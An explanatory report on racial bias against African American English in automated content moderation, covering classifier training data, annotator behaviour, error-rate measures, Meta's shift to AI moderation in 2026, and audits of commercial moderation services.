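# Racial bias in automated content moderation and the case for testing dialects before deployment

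## Moderation systems, African American English and kinds of error

Content moderation means setting and enforcing rules about what people may post on an online platform. Large platforms carry far more posts than their staff could read, so software does much of the enforcing by removing posts, hiding them, or passing them to a person to review. Researchers have repeatedly found racial bias in this software, and much of it concerns dialect. African American English (AAE) is a variety of English common among Black Americans. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that automated systems labelled tweets in AAE as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets.

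A wrong label can make a person lose a post, an audience or an account. A developer can check for racial bias before releasing a system, most simply by giving it the same message in two dialects and comparing the results. It is an open question in AI governance whether developers should have to run such a test and who could make them.

### One post, from score to appeal

Platforms find copies of known illegal images and videos by converting the originals into strings of characters, called hashes, and looking for uploads whose hashes match. This method requires no judgement of meaning, so it cannot be used to assess new text. For that, platforms use classifiers, machine-learning models that sort posts into categories, often after training on examples that people have labelled. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) dates their rapid spread to 2017, when Google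 announced that it would use them against terrorist and extremist material.

Toxicity classifiers score text for how rude, abusive or hateful it is. Sap and colleagues reported that Perspective, a publicly available classifier from Alphabet's subsidiary Jigsaw, gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6%. In AAE, "his ass" can simply mean "him", and speakers hear no insult in it. The second sentence is the equivalent in Standard American English (SAE), the variety that American schools teach.

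Platforms apply these scores by setting one or more thresholds, above which the system flags a post or acts on it. Kayyali describes hate speech classifiers that send a post to a human reviewer at a lower level of confidence and remove it automatically only at a very high one. Suppose a platform sets those levels at 70% and 90%. These numbers are invented, since companies have often refused to give such details. The system would then remove the AAE sentence before anyone at the company had read it, and let the SAE sentence through.

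Raising the threshold for removal spares more harmless posts but leaves more harmful ones up, and lowering it does the reverse. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said the company would tune its filters to require much higher confidence before removing content. Meta also said that month that it had begun using large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, to assess some content a second time before acting on it.

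Besides removing a post, a platform can put a warning screen over it, limit how widely it circulates, freeze the author's ability to post or comment, or suspend the account. Reduced reach is the hardest of these for an author to detect, because the post stays up and fewer people see it. An author who receives no notice has nothing to appeal.

An author who knows that a post was removed may appeal. Meta allows appeals except where there are extreme safety concerns, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, and restores posts either after an appeal or when it finds the mistake itself. It is less clear whether a person or an automated system decides the appeal. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people still handle high-risk decisions, such as reports to law enforcement and final decisions on appeals over disabled accounts. The examples do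 not include an appeal over a single removed comment.

### AAE as a dialect, and as a stand-in for race

AAE has its own grammar, which its speakers follow as consistently as SAE speakers follow theirs. "She be at the library" means that she is there regularly, a use of the verb that linguists call habitual "be". "She at the library", with no verb, means that she is there now. SAE has no verb form reserved for that distinction and has to add a word such as "usually". "She be at the library right now" sounds wrong to AAE speakers because habitual "be" doesn't fit with "right now".

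Another feature is negative concord, in which several negatives express a single negation, as in Spanish, instead of cancelling out. "I didn't tell nobody nothing" means "I didn't tell anybody anything". Many other varieties of English have it too, including some that white Americans speak.

Written AAE also has its own spellings and vocabulary, and it is easier to see why these cause trouble for a classifier. Some of the vocabulary consists of reclaimed slurs, which members of the group they once insulted now use without hostility. Sap and colleagues reported that a friendly greeting containing one scored 90% for toxicity, while "What's up, bro!" scored 7%. A ban on the word would catch the greeting as well as the insult. Habitual "be" and negative concord are not rude, whoever uses them, so there is no similar excuse for flagging them.

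Posts rarely include their author's race, so researchers often use AAE as a stand-in for it. This is imprecise because many Black Americans do not use AAE in every setting, or at all, and some people who are not Black do. Measuring the dialect adds more error. Sap and colleagues used a detector that other researchers had built from 60 million tweets with known locations and US census data on race. It uses a tweet's words to estimate the probability that the tweet is in AAE. A detector that relies on vocabulary may fail to detect a sentence whose only AAE feature is a missing verb.

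The detector's AAE estimates match writers' race only loosely. Sap and colleagues had one collection of tweets whose writers had stated their own race. In it, the correlation between the detector's estimate and a writer identifying as Black was 0.21, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The two measures therefore share about 4% of their variation (0.21 squared). AAE is still relevant to race, since tweets are short and a person who speaks AAE every day may write many that contain no sign of it. But a finding about AAE tweets may not hold for Black users, so anyone who wants to know about Black users has to collect data on them as well.

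### Speech by Black people, speech in AAE, speech about Black people

Discussions of racial bias in moderation often fail to distinguish an author's race from the dialect and subject of a post. If a Black lawyer posts "The hearing has moved to Thursday", a dialect test would not pick it up because the sentence has no features of African American English. "We be at my grandma's every Sunday" is in African American English, regardless of who typed it. "My manager said Black customers make him nervous" is about racism, but it is in Standard American English and its author could be of any race.

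Each can go wrong for a different reason. A classifier may have learned to associate the forms of AAE with abuse. It may flag the person who reports the manager's remark because the word "Black" appears so often in real attacks. It may also miss an attack on Black people that avoids the obvious words. A system that uses only the text has little information for judging the lawyer's case, but one that also used the account's history or network might treat her differently.

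These errors need different fixes. Sap and colleagues point out that earlier work on bias in hate speech data had dealt only with explicit mentions of identity, such as "woman", "atheist" or "queer". A developer could remove that bias entirely without changing how the system treats "We be at my grandma's". Sap and colleagues therefore tested separately for differences by dialect and by the author's race, and found a wider gap by dialect.

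### Two error rates

A moderation system can make two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that it flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful posts that it fails to flag. The invented counts below describe 10,000 posts, a tenth of them in AAE.

| Dialect | Harmless posts | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate | Harmful posts | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
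| SAE | 8,100 | 162 | 2% | 900 | 180 | 20% |
| AAE | 900 | 90 | 10% | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| All posts | 9,000 | 252 | 2.8% | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

The system is five times as likely to flag a harmless post written in AAE as one written in SAE. This is over-flagging, and the difference between the two rates is a dialect disparity. The miss rates in the table are equal. If the system had missed 40 of the 100 harmful AAE posts, the people those posts attack would have had less protection than others, which is called under-protection. A system can fail in both ways, and reducing over-flagging by simply letting more AAE posts through will tend to worsen under-protection.

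The bottom row of the table shows almost none of this. The system judges 9,548 of the 10,000 posts correctly, so its maker could truthfully call it 95% accurate. Kayyali warns that a platform that tells a lawmaker its system is "99% accurate" may mean any of several measures, such as accuracy in the strict sense (the share of all judgements that were right), recall (the share of harmful posts that the system caught, or 100% minus the miss rate) or precision (the share of flagged posts that were harmful).

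Meta publishes precision as its measure of over-enforcement. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one enforcement action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that users produced in one quarter of 2025. The two figures are compatible because precision is a share of the posts Meta acted on, while the 0.1% is a share of everything posted. Both still represent a large number of mistakes, since 0.1% of 100 billion posts is 100 million.

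Overall precision can also hide a disparity. In the table, 800 of the 1,052 flagged posts were correctly flagged, a precision of 76%. For AAE posts alone, it is 80 out of 170, or 47%. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), reviewers label a worldwide sample of the posts on which Meta has acted. Some posts get two reviewers, and a third settles disagreements. If those reviewers misread AAE, the statistics count a wrongful removal as correct.

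To count the harmless posts it has wrongly removed, Meta measures precision separately for different kinds of violation, such as spam and incitement, and adds up the results. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) says that applying spam's precision to incitement would not be appropriate. The same reasoning applies to dialects. Meta could also sort the sample by dialect, although someone would first have to identify the dialect of each post, which would introduce uncertainty.

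### How far moderation is automated in late 2026

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued in 2020 that the automation that platforms adopted early in the pandemic should be temporary. Six years later, EFF called automation a permanent feature of how platforms govern speech. The group also accepts the main argument for it, that software can spare human moderators from looking at horrific material for little pay.

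In 2026, the kind of moderation software changed, as did the share of the remaining human work it took over. Meta had for years combined AI with contract moderators from companies such as Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). In March, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI systems across its apps and rely less on outside vendors. It would deploy each system only after the system had consistently outperformed existing methods. The company said that the new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from around 80 languages, and can adapt to slang and "niche subcultures". That ability to adapt could help AAE speakers considerably. The added languages make no difference to them, because AAE is a variety of English, which Meta's systems already covered.

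By June, language models had replaced half of all human review requests at Meta, according to a Financial Times report summarized in heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). The newspaper also reported that Meta planned for AI to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. The first figure is half of the work that would otherwise have gone to a person, not half of all moderation decisions, many of which older classifiers were already making alone. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, left out the limit to certain types of content and concluded that AI would soon make virtually all decisions about posts and ads, which goes further than the plan heise describes.

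Some Meta staff objected. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* cites an insider who said that the models still removed harmless content or "shadow-banned" it (hid it without telling its author), and that there was too little oversight for such a rapid change. In November, employees made similar complaints to the Guardian. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports their claims that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, that some teams have shrunk to half or two-thirds of their former size, and that users find it harder to get mistakes corrected.

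Meta rejected the criticism. It told the Guardian that in its latest tests, the new systems on average made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more actual violations. Both accounts may be accurate, because the employees did not say how common the failures were and Meta did not say where its systems' errors occurred.

Suppose the counts in the table describe human reviewers, and an AI system replaces them. Wrongful flags on SAE posts fall from 162 to 102, while those on AAE posts rise from 90 to 117. The total drops from 252 to 219, which is 13% fewer mistakes if "mistakes" means wrongful flags. Suppose the system also catches 880 harmful posts where the humans caught 800, an increase of 10%. These results match both of Meta's figures, yet the false positive rate for AAE has risen from 10% to 13%. The same overall figures could also occur if AAE speakers received most of the improvement,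 so they don't show how the system affects any one dialect.

Kayyali thinks it highly unlikely that even a 10% error rate would affect all users evenly, because companies built these tools around an "average" user in richer countries. In an extreme case from an older generation of systems, Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time, according to documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked in 2021. EFF notes that Meta's systems also failed to detect hate speech in many instances. Language models may well do better. But Meta trained its new moderation models partly on past decisions by human reviewers, heise reports, so the models could have learned any habit those reviewers had of misreading AAE.

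Before deploying a moderation system, Meta compares the system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and says it evaluates fairness as well as accuracy. Meta's description of these tests includes no error rate for AAE or any other dialect.

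## How classifiers learn to treat dialect as offence

Researchers traced the source of this bias mainly between 2017 and 2022, in classifiers far simpler than the language models Meta now uses. Platforms did not disclose how their own systems worked, so the researchers trained their own classifiers on tweets that paid annotators had labelled. The error rates of those classifiers therefore don't describe current systems, and later audits have tested commercial services and language models directly. How the bias arose still matters, because a newer system that learns from labelled posts can learn it in the same way.

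The bias builds up in stages. Researchers collect tweets by searching for offensive words. Annotators then judge each tweet without knowing who wrote it or to whom, and their labels correlate with dialect. A model trained on those labels learns the correlation.

### Collecting the tweets

Abuse is rare on Twitter. Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, put it at between 0.1% and 3% of tweets, depending on the kind of abuse. A random sample would give a classifier few examples of abuse to learn from, so researchers usually search for tweets likely to be abusive.

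For *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, an online list of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech. They downloaded the timelines of the 33,458 users they found and drew about 25,000 tweets at random from those that contained a listed term. The list was a poor guide to hate speech. Annotators judged only 5% of the tweets to be hate speech and 76% to be offensive but not hateful. Some harmless tweets were in the sample only because they contained "charlie" or "bird", which Hatebase lists.

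Searching by keyword also affected whose speech the Hatebase dataset contained. Some listed terms are everyday words among AAE speakers, and people used them on Twitter much more often than the other terms. The search therefore collected too much AAE, as Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) explain in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*. A reclaimed slur on the list could bring in many friendly tweets, while an AAE tweet about the weather could enter only if it contained a listed term.

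Founta and colleagues tried to build a sample closer to ordinary Twitter. They collected 32 million tweets over eleven days in 2017 and picked 87.5% of their final 80,000 at random. The other 12.5% were tweets that an automatic measure rated as strongly negative in tone and that contained at least one word from two lists of offensive terms.

Annotators could label a tweet in this mostly random dataset as abusive, hateful, spam or normal. The definition of "abusive" covered strongly impolite language "using profanity" that might only "show intense emotion", so a delighted tweet full of swearing could count as abusive. Some labels that look like misreadings of AAE may be the result of annotators following the instructions.

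### Labels without context

According to *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021), annotators of the mostly random dataset saw only the text of each tweet, without the profile or the surrounding conversation. Of these annotators, 48% came from Venezuela and 9.8% from the United States. Five annotators judged each tweet, and at least four agreed on about 56% of the tweets. Five people who don't know AAE can all misread it in the same way, so their agreement is weaker evidence than usual that the labels are reliable. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber point out that the dataset's makers did not consider whether the annotators' location affected the results.

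Better instructions did not fully solve the problem. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues told their annotators to consider context and not to treat any word, however offensive, as proof of hate speech. The researchers still suspected that some annotators had skimmed for bad words. In one tweet labelled "hate speech", the writer complained that nobody was boycotting the "racist" team name Redskins.

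Sap and colleagues tested how much the missing context mattered. They took 1,351 tweets from the two datasets and asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, whether each tweet could offend anyone and whether it offended them personally. One group saw only the tweet. Another was also told which dialect software had identified in it, and a third was told the author's probable race. Five workers in each group rated each tweet, and the researchers counted "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1.

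Workers who saw only the text of AAE tweets gave them an average rating of 0.55 for offence to anyone. The average was 0.44 both among workers who were also told the dialect and among those told the author's likely race. The share of outright "yes" answers was 42.5% with the text alone, 33.1% with the dialect and 30.1% with the likely race. Workers' ratings of how offensive they personally found the tweets changed less, falling from 0.33 to 0.25 among those told the likely race and not falling significantly among those told only the dialect.

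The tweets were the same in every group, so the words alone did not determine the ratings. However, besides seeing a dialect label, the workers read in their instructions that the suffix "-ass" and the n-word spelled with a final "-a" are considered harmless in AAE. The ratings may have dropped partly because workers followed that hint or, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge, did not want to seem prejudiced. The experiment alone also can't show that the lower ratings are more accurate. That claim rests on separate linguistic research into what AAE speakers find offensive.

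### What annotators believe

Three-quarters of the workers in that experiment were White, which raises the question of whether annotators' race or opinions affect their labels. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts. Five were in AAE and contained no swearing, five contained swearing but no AAE, and five expressed prejudice against Black people. Another 173 people then rated parts of a larger set of 571 posts, in which AAE and swearing could occur together.

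Neither annotators' politics nor their beliefs predicted how offensive they found AAE posts without swearing. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call these posts racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, accounting for less than 1% of the variation. In the larger set, conservative annotators and those with more traditional values rated AAE posts as slightly more offensive.

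Beliefs made much more difference to how people rated attacks on Black people than to how they rated posts in AAE. Annotators with more racist beliefs tended to rate the five prejudiced posts as less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51, or about 26% of the variation. Training a classifier on such annotators' ratings would therefore weaken its protection against racism more than it would increase its over-flagging of AAE. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues also compared the annotators' ratings with scores from Perspective, Jigsaw's classifier. For racist posts, Perspective's scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs and 0.17 with those of annotators who scored low. The difference was just short of statistical significance, and the researchers called this comparison a pilot.

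The researchers had expected White annotators to find AAE posts more offensive than Black annotators did, but found no significant difference. Only 13% of the 641 participants were Black, so the study could have missed a small difference. Still, the result makes it doubtful that recruiting Black annotators would be enough to correct the labels. They suggest instead recruiting people who speak AAE or understand that its typical words are not inherently toxic.

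### From labels to error rates

Sap and colleagues used the dialect detector to measure how strongly the labels were associated with AAE. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.42 with the "offensive" label in the Hatebase dataset and 0.35 with the "abusive" label in the mostly random dataset. AAE was much more weakly associated with the labels for hate, with correlations of −0.06 and 0.14.

These correlations could come from annotators' mistakes, but they could also appear if every label were correct and the search had collected mostly the ruder AAE tweets. A classifier can't distinguish these two causes during training. Training adjusts it to reproduce the labels, and if most of the AAE it receives is labelled offensive, AAE spellings and vocabulary help it do so.

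Some of what a model learns this way is plainly an accident of how the data was collected. Sap and colleagues trained a simple model on the Hatebase dataset and found that it treated "charlie", "bird" and "yankees" as evidence against hate speech. These words are on the Hatebase list used to collect the tweets, and annotators had found nothing wrong with the tweets that contained them.

The researchers then trained a neural network on each dataset and tested it on tweets they had held back. The table compares its results for AAE with those for White-aligned English, which the detector associates with White neighbourhoods.

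| Training data | Dialect | Accuracy | Wrongly labelled offensive or abusive | Wrongly labelled as neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase | AAE | 94.3% | 46.3% | 1.1% |
| Hatebase | White-aligned | 87.5% | 9.0% | 7.9% |
| Mostly random | AAE | 81.4% | 26.0% | 4.2% |
| Mostly random | White-aligned | 82.7% | 4.5% | 30.5% |

The network trained on the Hatebase dataset wrongly labelled AAE tweets as offensive about five times as often as White-aligned tweets. The one trained on the mostly random dataset wrongly labelled AAE tweets as abusive almost six times as often. The last column shows the opposite error, passing tweets that annotators had flagged. Both networks made it about seven times as often for White-aligned tweets as for AAE tweets, although the figures for the mostly random dataset include missed spam.

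The researchers seem to have calculated the rate for each label separately. If so, the 46.3% includes both harmless AAE tweets and some that annotators had labelled hate speech but the network classified as only offensive.

### More accurate on AAE, and more unfair

The first two rows of the table show that the network was more accurate on AAE but also misclassified it as offensive far more often. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) explain this combination by the make-up of the dataset. Annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets in the Hatebase test set as offensive or hateful, leaving only 49 harmless ones.

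A program that flagged every AAE tweet without reading it would be right 97% of the time on this test set, even though it would wrongly flag every harmless one. Accuracy is calculated over all AAE tweets together, and there were too few harmless ones to lower it much. The White-aligned tweets were more mixed, so the network could not do as well by giving nearly all of them the same label.

The 46.3% is also a rough figure, because there were so few harmless AAE tweets that a handful of different decisions would change it noticeably. The mostly random dataset gives a better test. In that dataset, 71% of AAE tweets were labelled toxic, and the network was about equally accurate on both dialects, but the gap in wrongful flags was just as large.

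The accuracy advantage would reverse on a real platform, where most tweets are harmless. A system that wrongly flagged nearly half of harmless AAE tweets and a tenth of other harmless tweets would be much less accurate on AAE.

Two further points from Xia and colleagues suggest that the table may understate the problem. First, the test counts a wrongful flag as correct if the annotators made the same mistake, so the true false positive rate could be higher. Second, the annotators had passed the tweets that the test does count as false positives, so the network was amplifying the bias in its labels as well as copying it. A similar classifier, for example, flagged a tweet whose author was hungry and dirty and needed "dat shower and dem calories".

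Sap and colleagues ran the networks on 56 million tweets from outside the two datasets. The network trained on the Hatebase dataset gave AAE tweets an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, against 18.5% for White-aligned tweets. For the network trained on the mostly random dataset, the corresponding averages for "abusive" were 24.6% and 11.4%. Nobody had labelled these tweets, so the comparison assumes that tweets in the two dialects are equally toxic on average, which is open to dispute.

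The networks also classified 5.4 million tweets from 4,132 people who had stated their race in a survey. On average, they labelled 20.0% of tweets by Black authors as offensive, about 1.5 times the 13.5% for White authors. This gap is smaller than the one for dialect, but it is more direct evidence of racial bias because it does not depend on the dialect detector.

### Five datasets and two keywords

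Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber checked whether the problem was limited to a few datasets. They trained a classifier on each of five datasets, including the Hatebase dataset and the mostly random one, and ran each classifier on tweets by people who mainly used either AAE or White-aligned English. They chose a simple classifier that uses only words and short phrases because they expected any bias to come from the data. The table covers one negative label from each dataset and gives the share of tweets that received it.

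| How researchers gathered and labelled the tweets | Label | AAE | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seventeen terms, labelled by the researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Same collection, labelled by activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Hatebase terms, labelled by crowdworkers | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Ten keywords, labelled by the researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
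| Mostly random, labelled by crowdworkers | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

Classifiers trained on the five datasets used eleven negative labels between them. They gave nine of these significantly more often to AAE tweets than to White-aligned ones, and one showed no difference. The remaining label, "racism", was given to 0.1% of AAE tweets and 0.3% of White-aligned ones. Labels from feminist and anti-racist activists led to as wide a gap for sexism as the researchers' own labels, so annotators' commitment to equality did not prevent this bias.

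AAE tweets might receive negative labels more often simply because they contain more words that annotators dislike. To control for this, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber compared only tweets that shared a keyword. One keyword was the n-word spelled with a final "-a", which appeared in 2.25% of AAE tweets and 0.15% of White-aligned ones. The other was "bitch", which appeared in 1.7% and 0.5%.

Among tweets containing the same keyword, most of the gaps between AAE and White-aligned tweets shrank, and a few reversed. The Hatebase classifier labelled 58% of AAE tweets with the n-word as hate speech, compared with 65% of White-aligned ones. It gave the milder label "offensive" to 42% of the AAE tweets and 35% of the White-aligned ones. The classifier trained on the mostly random dataset labelled 91% of the AAE tweets with the n-word as hate speech and 93% of the White-aligned ones. Among tweets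 with "bitch", however, it labelled 7.4% of the AAE tweets as hate speech and 2.7% of the White-aligned ones.

The researchers conclude that the disparities tend to persist among tweets with the same keyword, which is true of many individual labels but not of whether these two classifiers flagged a tweet at all. If labels for hate are counted together with those for offence or abuse, both classifiers flagged more than 99% of the tweets containing the n-word, in either dialect. AAE speakers were still affected most, because the word alone was enough to get a tweet flagged and their tweets contained it fifteen times as often.

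### Dialect or profanity?

The keyword results support an objection to this whole line of research. If the dialect detector treats swearing as a sign of AAE, then "AAE" and "offensive" may correlate largely because both labels depend on swearing. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber concede that the detector may rely on some of the same words that annotators associate with abuse.

The detector recognises features of AAE that have nothing to do with swearing. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, who built it, checked it against 31 spellings that linguists had recorded in AAE on Twitter (*Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, 2016). All but one were at least as common in the language that the model associated with Black neighbourhoods as in the rest, and "iont" (for "I don't") was over 900 times as common. Their search pattern for habitual "be" matched about twelve times as often in tweets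 by users of that language as in tweets by users of White-aligned English. But the detector also picks up swearing, because the words most typical of the Black-aligned language included disguised swear words such as "axx".

Sap and colleagues tested the objection by leaving out all tweets that contained a given word, recalculating the correlations, and repeating this for every word in the vocabulary. Almost all the correlations held. The one between AAE and "abusive" fell slightly without "ass" and rose without "fucking", which is not typical of AAE. The exception was the correlation with "hateful" in the mostly random dataset, which dropped from 0.14 to 0.05 without the n-word, so that single word accounts for most of it. The test rules out any other single word as the explanation, but not swearing as a whole, because they never left out all the tweets with swear words at once.

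Swearing predicts the labels better than dialect does. In the mostly random dataset, Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.67 between a toxic label and the presence of a swear word. The correlation between the "abusive" label and AAE was 0.35.

In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) trained two classifiers based on BERT, an early language model, and applied them to AAE tweets. They then took about 6,000 tweets that contained swearing and replaced each swear word with a milder one of similar meaning. The share that the Hatebase classifier labelled offensive fell from 96% to 64%. The share that the other classifier labelled abusive fell from 68% to 51%, and the share it labelled hateful fell from 28% to 5%.

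Word choice clearly matters a great deal, but 64% is still more than twice the 28% rate for AAE tweets in general. Imperfect editing explains some of this. In a check of 50 reworded tweets, 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. Some of the tweets were insults even without the swearing. Others were neither badly edited nor insulting, such as "Nah you my man bruh", which both classifiers still flagged. Bose, Pandey and Fund repeated the experiment in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* and confirmed that removing swear words reduced flagging, but found that the size of the reduction depended heavily on which replacements they used.

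Harris and colleagues also looked for an effect of grammar by searching 50,000 AAE tweets for phrases that represent four kinds of AAE grammar, such as "I be" and "ain't nobody". The Hatebase classifier labelled between 25% and 29% of the tweets in each group as offensive, much the same as in the whole collection. This is weak evidence that grammar has little effect. The other tweets in the collection were also in AAE, so the comparison can't show whether the same messages would have been labelled offensive less often in SAE. The list of phrases also included "gonna" and "wanna", which are common in many kinds of English. The researchers recommend a direct comparison with SAE.

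A later study, *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024), counted expressions from a dictionary of AAE instead of using the detector. It tested six ready-made tools that score toxicity or sentiment, and controlled for grammar and for the types of word in each text. The number of AAE expressions repeatedly remained a significant predictor of worse scores, more strongly in tweets and YouTube videos than in recorded interviews. In one pair of sentences, neither containing profanity, Perspective scored "I can't forget you" at 4% for toxicity and "Cant fuhgit you" at 24%. Detoxify, an open-source classifier, went from 3% to 76%. A single pair proves little, and the tools may have scored "fuhgit" as a disguised swear word, though that would still be an error caused by its spelling.

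Swearing and reclaimed slurs probably account for much of the measured gap, though no study has established how much would remain without them. This does not rule out bias in the classifiers. The gap between self-identified Black and White authors did not depend on the dialect detector, and annotators who knew a tweet's dialect rated the same words less offensive. If a word is friendly in African American English (AAE) and hostile elsewhere, a classifier that flags it everywhere will wrongly flag AAE speakers' friendly uses, even though it applies the same rule to everyone.

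## Audits of commercial services and language models

Audits published since 2024 have tested commercial services and language models instead of researchers' own classifiers, and the results vary by system. Some filters still flag harmless AAE much more often than harmless SAE. OpenAI's moderation service almost never did so in a paired test, but it missed slightly more toxic content in AAE than in SAE. The larger language models' judgments of slurs depend on who is speaking, much as people's do, although biases remain.

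Outsiders can test the moderation services that companies offer to other websites and the models that anyone can download, but they generally can't run test posts through Meta's internal systems and see the scores.

### Five commercial services

Instead of building its own classifier, a website can send its users' comments to a moderation service, which returns scores for categories such as insults and hate speech. The website then chooses its own thresholds. In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Jigsaw's Perspective. They sent these services five million queries between March and August 2024, using texts from four datasets.

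The Civil Comments and HateXplain datasets contain mostly open hostility. The other two, the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and ToxiGen, contain more implied insults. People wrote the texts in SBIC, while a language model generated part of ToxiGen. Each cell of the table gives the false positive rate, then the miss rate.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
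| Amazon | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 39.1% / 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9.0% / 53.4% | 5.6% / 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

The 33.2% miss rate given for OpenAI on ToxiGen looks wrong. Half of the ToxiGen texts were hateful, and Hartmann and colleagues reported an accuracy of 70.3% on the full set. With a false positive rate of 5.6%, that accuracy implies a miss rate of about 54%.

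Error rates depended heavily on the dataset. Perspective wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless texts in ToxiGen and 42.3% of those in HateXplain. All five services wrongly flagged more than 40% of the harmless texts in HateXplain and missed at least a third of the hateful ones in ToxiGen. This suggests that the services respond more to offensive words than to what a text means. The datasets are full of hard cases, so these rates don't predict how many everyday comments a website would wrongly remove.

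Perspective looked much better in Jigsaw's own tests. These measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen toxic text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 50%. Jigsaw reported between 97% and 99%. Hartmann and colleagues got 97% on Civil Comments, a dataset Jigsaw had published, but 70% on HateXplain. A company that tests its classifier only on data like its training data can honestly report a result that doesn't hold for other data.

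Some of the errors come from the threshold rather than the scores. On ToxiGen, Perspective's AUC was 83%, so it usually scored hateful texts higher than harmless ones, yet it missed three-quarters of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged almost nothing. A lower threshold would have caught more hateful texts but also wrongly flagged more harmless ones. Only Jigsaw gave its customers real guidance on choosing a threshold. Google left the choice to the customer and disclaimed responsibility for how businesses used the scores.

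### Speech about Black people and reclaimed slurs

Hartmann and colleagues compared texts about eight groups, including Black people, regardless of dialect, so none of these rates compares AAE with SAE. The services ranked texts about Black people more accurately than texts about most of the other groups, but still tended to over-flag harmless texts about Black people.

Hartmann and colleagues tested whether the word "black" itself raised the scores by replacing it with "white" and leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. They did the same for 33 other identity words. "Being Black is fun" scored 0.31 on average across the services and "Being White is fun" scored 0.33, so the word made almost no difference in this sentence. Over thousands of sentences, "black" did raise scores, but only slightly. Words for LGBTQ people raised them most, especially "gay". Hartmann and colleagues give "black"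 as their example of an identity term on which services rely, but their results support "gay" more strongly.

The likely source of such effects is the labelled data, as with the tweet datasets. Of the HateXplain sentences that contained one of the identity words and were suitable for swapping, annotators had labelled 85% as hate speech.

The researchers also estimated how much each word in a misjudged text had pushed its score up or down. Two spellings of the n-word, including the one with a final "-a", were among the five words that contributed most to OpenAI's wrongful flags on HateXplain. Two of the researchers then read 928 wrongly flagged texts from HateXplain and ToxiGen and recorded what had gone wrong in each. The table gives the most relevant reasons and their share of each service's wrongful flags.

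| Reason for the wrongful flag | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | 20% | 18% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Description of a hateful topic or event | 16% | 35% | 9% | 12% | 16% |
| Reply that criticises hate speech | 9% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 9% |
| Slur or swear word used harmlessly | 16% | 5% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| Reclaimed slur | 6% | 0% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
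| Dialect | 7% | 1% | 6% | 7% | 5% |

Posts that describe or criticise hatred made up between 16% and 44% of the wrongful flags, depending on the service. This error would affect someone who posts about a racist manager. Dialect accounted for at most 7% of the wrongful flags.

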